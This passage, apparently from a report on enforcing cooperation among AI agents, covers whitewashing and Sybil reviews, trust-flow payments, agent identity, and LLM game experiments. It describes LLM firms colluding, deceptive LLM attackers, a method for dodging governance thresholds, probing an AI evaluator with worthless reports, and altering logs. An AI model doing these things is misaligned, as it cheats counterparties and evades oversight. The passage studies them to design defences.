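If names are free, buyers can impose a similar cost by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention under which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. In the research market, a newcomer could deliver its first report free and also pay the buyer 3.3. It would then lose 9.3 on a job that normally earns 4, leaving it 13.3 worse off, the same amount as the fee. An expelled seller would have to pay these dues again.

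When agents can change names freely, some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable, because an expelled seller could otherwise return under a new name without loss. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues by accepting worse terms. Their result applies to a large market in which players meet at random, have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, they could welcome newcomers and threaten to mistreat them all after the first breach, but an accidental breach would soon trigger that threat in a market where mistakes happen.

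A cheating seller that returns under a new identity can pay the dues to a buyer that is a Sybil identity it also owns, so they cost it nothing. A fee prevents this only if the seller cannot recover the money, for instance because a smart contract destroys it.

A refundable stake is easier on honest sellers. A seller locks up 13.3 when it registers, gets it back if it leaves with a clean record, and loses it if it is expelled. The seller that wants to do three jobs can then afford to join, since it gives up only the use of its money until it leaves. But the stake is a kind of bond, so someone has to decide whether the seller committed a breach.

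### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, and it has been in use on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and other accounts can post scores for it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and score on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but that part was not yet in use at the time of the study.

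| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
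| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the 173,473 registrations correspond to a usable agent. On Ethereum, 53% do not even link to a file describing the agent. Xiong and colleagues describe the services in the second row as live in their abstract, but they counted services that agents declare, so the share that works may be even lower. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered identities at more than 550,000 by October 2026, but identities are so cheap to register that this total is weak evidence of how many agents are trading.

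#### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the chain's currency to post anything, so Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked accounts across the three blockchains and flagged reviewers that shared a funder in this way.

A shared first funder suggests common control but does not prove it, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange into new accounts may also share one. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidate campaigns. The method can also miss an operator that funds each account from a different source.

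The accounts' behaviour strengthens the case. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, almost three quarters of the chain's feedback. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, which the rule on first funders ignores. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never acted again.

#### The price of a reputation

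The register stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can still rate it from a new account. If the research job is priced in dollars, a seller gains $6 from one breach, which is enough to pay for about 2,200 feedback records on Base. A whitewasher can therefore replace a ruined reputation with a better one for a few cents.

Changing an agent's average rating may not take many records. The register's own summary function calculates a plain average and accepts scores of almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. If scores could not exceed 100, raising the average of n ratings from m to a target τ would take n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect scores. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 would need 20 more to reach 90, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. A median would resist one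 extreme score, but an owner could still shift it by outnumbering the honest reviewers at that price.

The standard warns users about unfiltered averages and relies on them to choose which reviewers to count. It leaves more elaborate scoring to outside services. Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected system for rating the reviewers does not yet exist. Scores are also hard to compare, because different reviewers use the same field for ratings from 0 to 5, ratings from 0 to 100, or an agent's revenue in dollars.

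Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the scores misled anyone into losing money.

### Requiring proof of payment

A stricter register would accept feedback only from accounts that had paid for the agent's work. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of the reviewers on Base had never sent a payment of the type used by x402, a protocol for paying for web services.

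Requiring payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but a seller can use a fake buyer to hire its own agent and lose only any fees. With a marketplace fee of 5%, a fake review on a payment of 10 costs 0.50, so a gain of 6 buys 12 of them, compared with 2,200 at the current price on Base. Weighting reviews by the amount paid does not remove the problem, because 1,000 of invented business costs only 50 at the same fee.

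Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers stake money and lose it if someone successfully disputes their review. Like a deposit from accusers, this works only if the agents trust someone to judge which reviews are false.

### Trust that flows through known partners

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation rule that treats all names alike can withstand Sybil identities. An owner could copy the whole market with fake names, including every rating, and such a rule would have to give the copy of the best seller the same score as the original. A buyer can tell the two sellers apart by starting from agents it already trusts, as long as none of those agents has vouched for anyone in the copy.

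AgentValve applies this idea to payments. It records how much each agent trusts others, as an amount of money, and lets a buyer pay a seller only if a chain of trust connects them. A payment of 10 works as follows:

1. The buyer finds one or more paths to the seller with at least 10 of unused trust between them.
2. A smart contract checks the paths, pays the seller and reserves the trust along them, so that no other payment can use it.
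3. If the buyer reports good work, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds 10 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller.
4. If the buyer reports bad work, the contract permanently removes the reserved trust. If the report is neutral or never arrives, the contract frees the trust and adds nothing.

Suppose honest agents extend trust of 20 in total to a group of names that one cheat controls. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group uses part of this 20, so at most two payments of 10 can be at risk at once. The cheat can add 10,000 names, let them trust each other without limit, and make fake purchases among them, but none of this increases the 20 that honest agents extend.

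New sellers get their first trust from agents called TrustRoots, which the network's founders choose. A seller that wants 10 of trust pays a non-refundable fee of 10, so it gains nothing by taking a single payment of 10 and disappearing. Zhang and colleagues assume that the TrustRoots are honest, so the system still relies on trusted parties.

#### Results

In tests with up to 10,000 fake names, the amount at risk stayed constant. It grew in proportion to the number of names under two simpler rules, which added up positive reviews or the value of reported deals. The tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since the limit follows from the proof. Approving a payment between direct partners cost between $0.04 and $0.21 at the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used, or up to about 2% of a $10 job.

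Malicious buyers can file false complaints, which destroy trust between honest agents. To do this, they need a trust link into the honest network, which they can create only by paying honest sellers and reporting good work. If paths can have at most six links, malicious buyers can destroy at most 50 units of trust for every 10 units they pay honest agents. They can also repeatedly reserve trust without giving feedback, which blocks honest payments until each reservation expires. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

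A shortage of trust also blocks honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. AgentValve approved only 13% of sample payments when each could use only one short path, and 50% when each could use up to eight paths of up to ten links. The network had too little trust for another 44%, however many paths were allowed and however long they were. In denser artificial networks, almost all payments went through when the software could combine a few long paths.

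The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one time, not to total losses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that positive feedback can raise the limit, and that a cheat can reuse trust if the buyer does not recognise the fraud in time. Suppose the cheat with trust of 20 sells only worthless reports for 10 each, and buyers praise every report whose faults they miss. Each detected fraud then removes 10 of trust, and each undetected one adds 10. If buyers detect each fraud with probability q = 0.9, the cheat sells an average of 2.5 worthless reports before its trust runs out. At q = 0.6 it sells 10, and at q = 0.5 the average is infinite because expected gains in trust equal expected losses. Flow-based trust makes extra names useless, but buyers still need good evidence about the work.

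### Binding agents to people and companies

An authority that knows who owns each agent can prevent both abuses directly. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as checking a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to number plates, which link cars to people through a register. Expelling an agent can then mean expelling its owner, and a cheated buyer knows whom to sue.

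They also propose agent IDs, each of which identifies one running instance of an agent and can carry further information, such as certificates or a link to its owner. If a seller's agent splits a job among several subagents, their IDs could show that they all belong to the same agent. Otherwise, a buyer might mistake five subagents for five independent sources.

#### Current standards

Standards for such identities are still in development. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed them at its 127th meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session on how identifying a piece of software differs from identifying a particular instance of it. Flanagan also points out that knowing which software makes a request reveals little about whether that software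 has permission to make it.

Other projects focus on the people behind agents. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* (June 2026) describes x401, a protocol from the company Proof that lets an online service request evidence of who authorised an agent. The article also reports that China has announced a national standard for connecting agents, with a common framework for managing their identities, and that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities. Evidence of authorisation prevents whitewashing only if the service also records which owners it has expelled and can recognise them later.

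#### Privacy

Owners may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could steal the stored identity data. Flanagan is particularly concerned that services could combine the traces left by a person's agents. An agent's instructions may reveal, for example, that its user has a medical condition and is secretly attending a job interview.

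A buyer may not need the owner's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when someone needs legal redress, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails because people can discard their online identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings that give each participant one online persona. Holding them all at the same time would prevent anyone from attending two.

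If a person uses the same persona everywhere, services can still link that person's activities. Giving each person one persona per marketplace would avoid this and still prevent whitewashing within a marketplace. But a seller expelled from one marketplace could then join another with a clean record.

#### Rented and stolen credentials

People can also rent out their identities. If someone will let a stranger's agent register in their name for 5, an expelled seller can return for that price, well below the 13.3 needed to deter cheating at δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The price will rise if people who lend their names have to pay for the agent's breaches, or can no longer use their own agents after an expulsion.

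Companies can serve the same purpose. If registering a new company costs 100, having to pay that to return deters an agent from cheating for a gain of up to 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. This is more than enough for the research job, but not for an agent that can steal 10,000. The register must therefore identify the people who control a company, or require more money from agents that handle large sums.

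An agent that steals an identity avoids the recurring fee for holding one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if an authority discovers and revokes lost or stolen identities. Until the authority revokes a stolen identity, its owner also risks expulsion for the thief's breaches.

#### Dependence on the issuer

The survey describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but the issuer must give each party exactly one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive for a large network. A dishonest issuer could sell extra identities or exclude an honest agent by refusing or revoking its identity. The parties therefore rely on a trusted third party again, though the issuer doesn't need to see their deals.

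Competition between issuers doesn't guarantee careful checks. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. With several issuers, an owner may also be able to obtain Sybil identities by getting one from each. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but that would further reduce privacy.

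### A genuine name for a changed agent

Even a perfect identity system establishes only who owns an agent. The owner can still change the agent's model or instructions while keeping its name and record. Chan and colleagues note that certified claims about an agent's behaviour may become outdated as the agent operates, and that users may modify their agents.

An agent's identity can also change owners. Under ERC-8004, it is a token that the owner can transfer, so an honest seller that leaves the market could sell its identity to a cheat. The blockchain shows the transfer, so buyers can discount earlier ratings. But they can't see the change if the seller hands over the private key instead.

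Attestation can show whether the program has changed, but a market then needs a rule for what happens to the old record. Carrying the record over to every new version can mislead buyers when an update makes the program worse, while starting afresh each time lets an owner whitewash a bad record by announcing an update. A market can avoid both problems by keeping breaches on the owner's record through every update and counting good work only toward the version that did it.

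## Choosing a combination and testing it with AI agents

The conditions for boycotts, bonds and new names fit into a single comparison. A seller that cheats on the research job saves 6 and raises the chance of an alarm from f to q. An alarm can cost it the payment still in escrow (E), its bond (B) and its later business. It will give up later profits worth V only if that is cheaper than paying F for a new name that buyers trust as much as the old one. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

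(q − f) × (E + B + δ × min(V, F)) ≥ 6,

where min(V, F) is the smaller of the two and δ is the chance of another job.

### Five questions

| Question | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the parties meet again? | Count lost business as part of the penalty | Leave it out, unless other buyers will hear of a breach |
| Can a program check performance? | Let the escrow contract release the payment | Agree on an evaluator and estimate its errors |
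| Can they post collateral? | Lock a bond for whatever part of the penalty is missing | Raise the price, split the job or find a guarantor |
| How noisy is the evidence? | Keep the penalties small | Improve the checks before raising the penalties |
| What does a new identity cost? | If a lot, count the loss of a good name | If nothing, rely on escrow and bonds alone |

Suppose a seller saves 6 by sending a worthless report, and a check flags 30% of worthless reports and 5% of good ones. Sending a worthless report then raises the chance of an alarm by 0.25, so an alarm must cost the seller 6/0.25 = 24 to remove the gain. Escrow supplies 10 of this. If a new name costs 5 and the chance of another job is 0.9, losing the old name adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A bond of 9.5 covers the rest.

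The designer should also calculate how much false alarms cost an honest seller. In this example, they cost 5% of 24, or 1.2 per job, out of a profit of 4. If the cost exceeds the profit, honest sellers will leave, and the parties will need better evidence, a smaller deal, or a court or platform.

### Three cases

#### A one-off data purchase

A buyer wants 10,000 current shop prices, offers 10 for them and will never deal with the seller again. Collecting the prices costs the seller 6, and inventing them costs nothing. The seller can also take a new name for free, so the buyer can rely only on escrow and bonds.

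A program can check this work by picking one entry at random after delivery and looking it up on the shop's website. Suppose 1% of honestly collected prices are out of date and invented prices are always wrong. A seller that invents a share x of the entries saves 6x, but its chance of failing the check rises by 0.99x, so it loses 9.9x in expected payment. Honest work is more profitable for every x, so escrow is enough without a bond. Checking five entries and rejecting the data if any is wrong would make honest sellers fail 4.9% of the time instead of 1%.

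If the program runs in an attested enclave, neither side has to hand over the data or the money first. The parties must then trust the chip, the ledger and the shop's website, and the seller must not be able to predict which entry the program will pick.

#### A long supply relationship

Suppose the buyer orders a research report every week, with a 98% chance of another order each time. The buyer uses the weak check described above, so an alarm must cost the seller 24. The buyer knows which company it is dealing with, so a new name would not help the seller.

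The seller can pay this penalty in free reports, each of which costs it 10 in lost revenue. It needs to give three, because two are slightly too few. False alarms will then make an honest seller deliver 15% of its reports free, which it can make up for by raising its price from 10 to 11.76. But three free reports are worth over 35 to the buyer, so the buyer must not control the check.

Free reports don't deter a seller that is about to quit. For the last order, the payment in escrow and a bond must total 24, so the bond must be about 12. Since the seller might quit without notice, it should post the bond at the start. At an interest rate of 10%, locking up 12 for a year costs 1.20, or about 2 cents per order.

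#### A shared resource

Twenty agents with different owners use one data service, which slows down when they send too many queries. Suppose an extra query is worth 0.1 to the agent that sends it but reduces the combined payoff of the other nineteen by 0.3 through delays. The agents interact constantly, but each of the others loses less than 0.02 per query, so it has little reason to punish anyone.

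A program at the entrance to the service can count queries almost without error, but a limit on queries per name would fail if names are free, because an owner with ten names would get ten allowances. A charge of 0.3 per query, taken from a prepaid balance, works however many names an owner has. The operator can spend the income on more capacity but must not share it equally among the names, because an owner that added twenty names to its existing one would collect more than half of it.

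### CoopEval

These calculations assume that agents respond to incentives. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models do, in a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs from 0 to 3;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns;
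- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers name prices from 2 to 5 and the lower one wins a bonus at the other's expense, so that each wants to undercut the other;
- a three-player public goods game, in which the game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played three times in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

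#### The mechanisms

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. In the basic version, players saw their new partner's recent games. In the extended version, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a published rule that depends on how many players delegate. A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if everyone signs. The players themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

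#### The theorem

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and extended reputation each allow players to reach, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the payoffs of any outcome that is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, further rounds must be likely enough.

In the proofs, the mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate to it. Otherwise, it defects for those who delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that doesn't delegate therefore gets at most 1 instead of 2. The contract requires each player to pay a large sum to every other player who cooperates. These payments cancel out when everyone cooperates.

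Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium for basic reputation, and it may rest on empty threats. The same applies to the versions of repetition and reputation used in the experiments, because they cut off the history after three rounds. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether models choose it.

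#### The results

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | No figure |
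| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | No figure |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including models that did not reason first. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but achieved only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game. Contracts achieved most of that gain, which supports charging the users of a shared resource instead of relying on their restraint.

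Reputation worked surprisingly poorly in CoopEval. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, and information about earlier partners made the results worse. Raising the chance of further rounds did not help either, although in theory it should. Reputation worked much better in the gossip experiments of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents read written judgements instead of lists of moves, expected far more rounds and played only against copies of themselves. The low scores in CoopEval may therefore be due more to how it presented the records than to reputation itself.

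#### Selection for successful models

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more make up a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps. The models do not change. With mediators, for example, GPT-4o at first averages 0.24, partly because it often fails to delegate, while Gemini with reasoning averages 0.87. As GPT-4o's share shrinks, the others meet more partners that delegate, and the population average rises to 1. Without a mechanism, this selection removes the more cooperative models and the average falls.

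Tewolde and colleagues could not make this calculation for reputation, because it needs a payoff for each pairing of models, and models in their reputation games play with a mix of partners. The figures near 1 also describe populations after unsuccessful models have dropped out, whereas in an open market anyone can add another bad agent.

#### Assumed enforcement

In CoopEval, the experimenters' software played the mediators' moves, collected the contract payments and reported past actions accurately. The ranking therefore shows how the mechanisms compare when someone enforces them. Mediators and contracts, the two best mechanisms, rely most on enforcement by a third party, while repetition needs only an accurate memory of past actions. For two agents without a trusted third party, the 0.59 for repetition may be a better guide than the 0.80 for contracts.

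*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that such comparisons largely omit the cost of the mechanisms. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a fee of 0.08 points per player per round would cancel the advantage of contracts over repetition.

### A simulated marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares more mechanisms in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods. Producing a unit lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raises it by 3. Each agent barters with seven to nine fixed neighbours, and a fifth of its stock spoils each round. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

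Each condition ran once, for 200 rounds. Attackers, which always defected, joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table gives the average total utility of the honest agents.

| Condition | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A program that carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can choose new neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
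| Governance | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | A public score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Complaints for a fee of 1, with a penalty of 5 on the guilty | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Paying 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

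Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than messages alone. The messages-only baseline was hard to beat because it already included repeated dealing, since agents dealt with the same neighbours throughout and remembered how each had behaved.

Mediation prevents either side from defecting once both delegate, and both delegated in 57.8% of trades. It was also free, and agents read in their prompt that delegation was their strongest tool against defection. Part of mediation's lead may come from that advice.

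#### Contracts and punishment

Contracts ranked first in CoopEval but fell below the baseline in the marketplace. In CoopEval, the players voted on one contract and signed it. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the baseline, and breached 21.3% of the contracts that fell due. In CT-Bench, where contracts in code raised joint reward, the players also did not have to carry out the contracts themselves. A designer should therefore count how many steps an agent has to get right before a contract protects it.

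With costly sanctions, utility was 41% below the baseline even before any attackers arrived. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving punishment to others, but if nobody had paid to punish, utility should have stayed near the baseline. Honest agents may instead have spent utility on fining each other, much as fines reduced payoffs in the public goods studies.

#### Stronger attacks

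Ng and Shen then gave the attackers a language model and tested six versions of the attackers' instructions against mediation. The attackers still defected on every trade, but they could now choose what to say. In the most successful version, they mentioned a real trade from the public ledger and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent attractive offers to waste honest agents' goods and attention. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, to 1,350.

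Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. The evidence is thin. A change of 13.3% between single runs could be largely chance, since the first version of the instructions raised honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen define robustness relative to a market that faces the same attack without a mechanism, but they report no run of that market. The attackers also never built up a good record before cheating, and the mediator was a program they could not corrupt.

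### Governance graphs

Ng and Shen adapted their governance condition from the governance graph developed in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The graph is a published list of the states an agent can be in and the rules for moving between them. An agent starts as active. Violations can move it to a warning, then a fine and finally suspension, and good conduct can move it back. One program checks public data for violations, and another carries out only the moves the graph allows. As with a bond, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from a violation.

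Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues aimed to break up agreements between agents. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to sell, and could raise profits by taking one product each. They ran each condition 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Severe collusion, judged by how far the firms divided the market, appeared in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with a written ban and 5.6% with the graph. Fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit changed behaviour, but the ban had no reliable effect.

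The ungoverned runs are also evidence about self-enforcing agreements. The firms could not talk to each other, but half the time they reached and kept a severe division of the market, apparently through repeated dealing alone.

The graph's success is harder to judge because the programs fined firms for the same patterns that the study used to measure collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Ng and Shen's version, for example, acts when an agent defects on more than 40% of its recent trades, or three times on the same partner within five rounds. An agent can avoid triggering either rule by cheating on every third trade and picking a different partner each time.

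Whoever runs these programs can take agents' money and exclude them, which makes the operator a trusted third party. A smart contract on a blockchain could collect the fines instead, but only from money that agents have already deposited.

### A test plan

CoopEval and the marketplace simulation leave out many of the ways enforcement fails. A designer can test for these with a combination that should work on paper. Suppose the research job has 10 in escrow and a bond of 5, and the evaluator catches 60% of worthless reports and rejects 5% of good ones. Cheating raises the seller's chance of losing the 15 by 55 percentage points, which costs 8.25 on average and saves the 6 it would take to do the work. An honest seller earns 3.25 on average, after the cost of the work and wrongful rejections.

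The designer should first run the same agents and attackers with and without the combination, counting fees as losses. Distinguishing a 5% breach rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 jobs in each condition, and more if jobs in the same run influence each other.

#### Add noise

The tester gradually raises the share of good reports that the evaluator rejects. The combination should deter cheating until that share reaches 20%, when cheating costs 0.4 × 15 = 6. The combination fails if sellers start cheating well before that point. It also fails if honest sellers turn down jobs, because even at 20% they would still earn 1 on average. In longer relationships, it also fails if two honest agents keep punishing each other after a single false alarm.

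#### Replace partners

Escrow and bonds do not depend on the same agents dealing with each other again, so the breach rate should stay the same when every job brings a new partner. If it rises, the agents were keeping their agreements to get future business, and the bond was doing less to prevent breaches than the designer thought. In CoopEval, payoffs were 0.59 with fixed partners and at most 0.32 with changing ones.

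The tester can also replace a seller's model with a worse one halfway through the test but keep the seller's name. The combination fails if buyers keep trusting the seller's old record long after quality drops.

#### Let agents change names

Suppose sellers with a clean record may skip the bond. An alarm then costs them only the 10 in escrow, so cheating costs 5.5 on average, slightly less than it saves. The threat of losing a good name has to make up the difference. At δ = 0.9, it does so only if a new name with an equally good record costs at least 1. The tester lets owners buy names and invent customers at progressively lower prices, down to almost zero, as the ERC-8004 study suggests.

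Enforcement has failed if an owner that cheats, drops its name and returns under a new one earns more than an honest owner. Comparing owners' profits would reveal this, but counting breaches per name would hide it, because an owner might cheat only once under each name.

#### Bribe the evaluator

A seller would pay up to 6.75 for a guaranteed pass, because it would then earn 10 from a worthless report instead of 3.25 from honest work. The buyer would pay up to 15 to have a good report rejected, because it would recover its 10, collect the bond of 5 and keep the report. The tester offers the evaluator both kinds of bribe in rising amounts. The combination fails if the evaluator changes a verdict for less than the corresponding limit.

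Offering money to an AI judge would not influence it, so the tester instead lets sellers submit many versions of a worthless report and learn which ones pass. If more than 55% of these versions pass, cheating becomes profitable again.

#### Raise the stakes

Multiplying the price, costs and bond by 100 should not change how often agents breach, because the gain from breaching and the penalty for it grow in proportion. If breaches become more common, good conduct at low stakes did not reliably predict conduct at high stakes. The test should let owners rewrite their agents' instructions between runs, since higher stakes give them more reason to do so.

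In a second version, the escrow and bond stay the same, but one job in fifty gives the seller access to a customer list worth 100. The penalty deters cheating only for gains up to 8.25. If the seller works honestly forty-nine times and then takes the list, a slightly larger bond will not fix the problem, so the buyer has to keep the list out of the seller's reach.

#### Substitute stronger models

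The models in CoopEval and the marketplace date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find loopholes that these missed, such as withholding the last payment, as happened in the catering games of Sajja and colleagues. The tester should upgrade the model on one side at a time. The combination fails if a stronger seller earns more from an older buyer than it would by trading honestly, even if it breaks no rule that the program checks.

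A stronger model may also attack parts of the system that a simulation leaves out, for example by altering the log or exploiting a bug in the escrow contract. The final runs should therefore use the actual contract, evaluator and register of names, with sums the testers can afford to lose.
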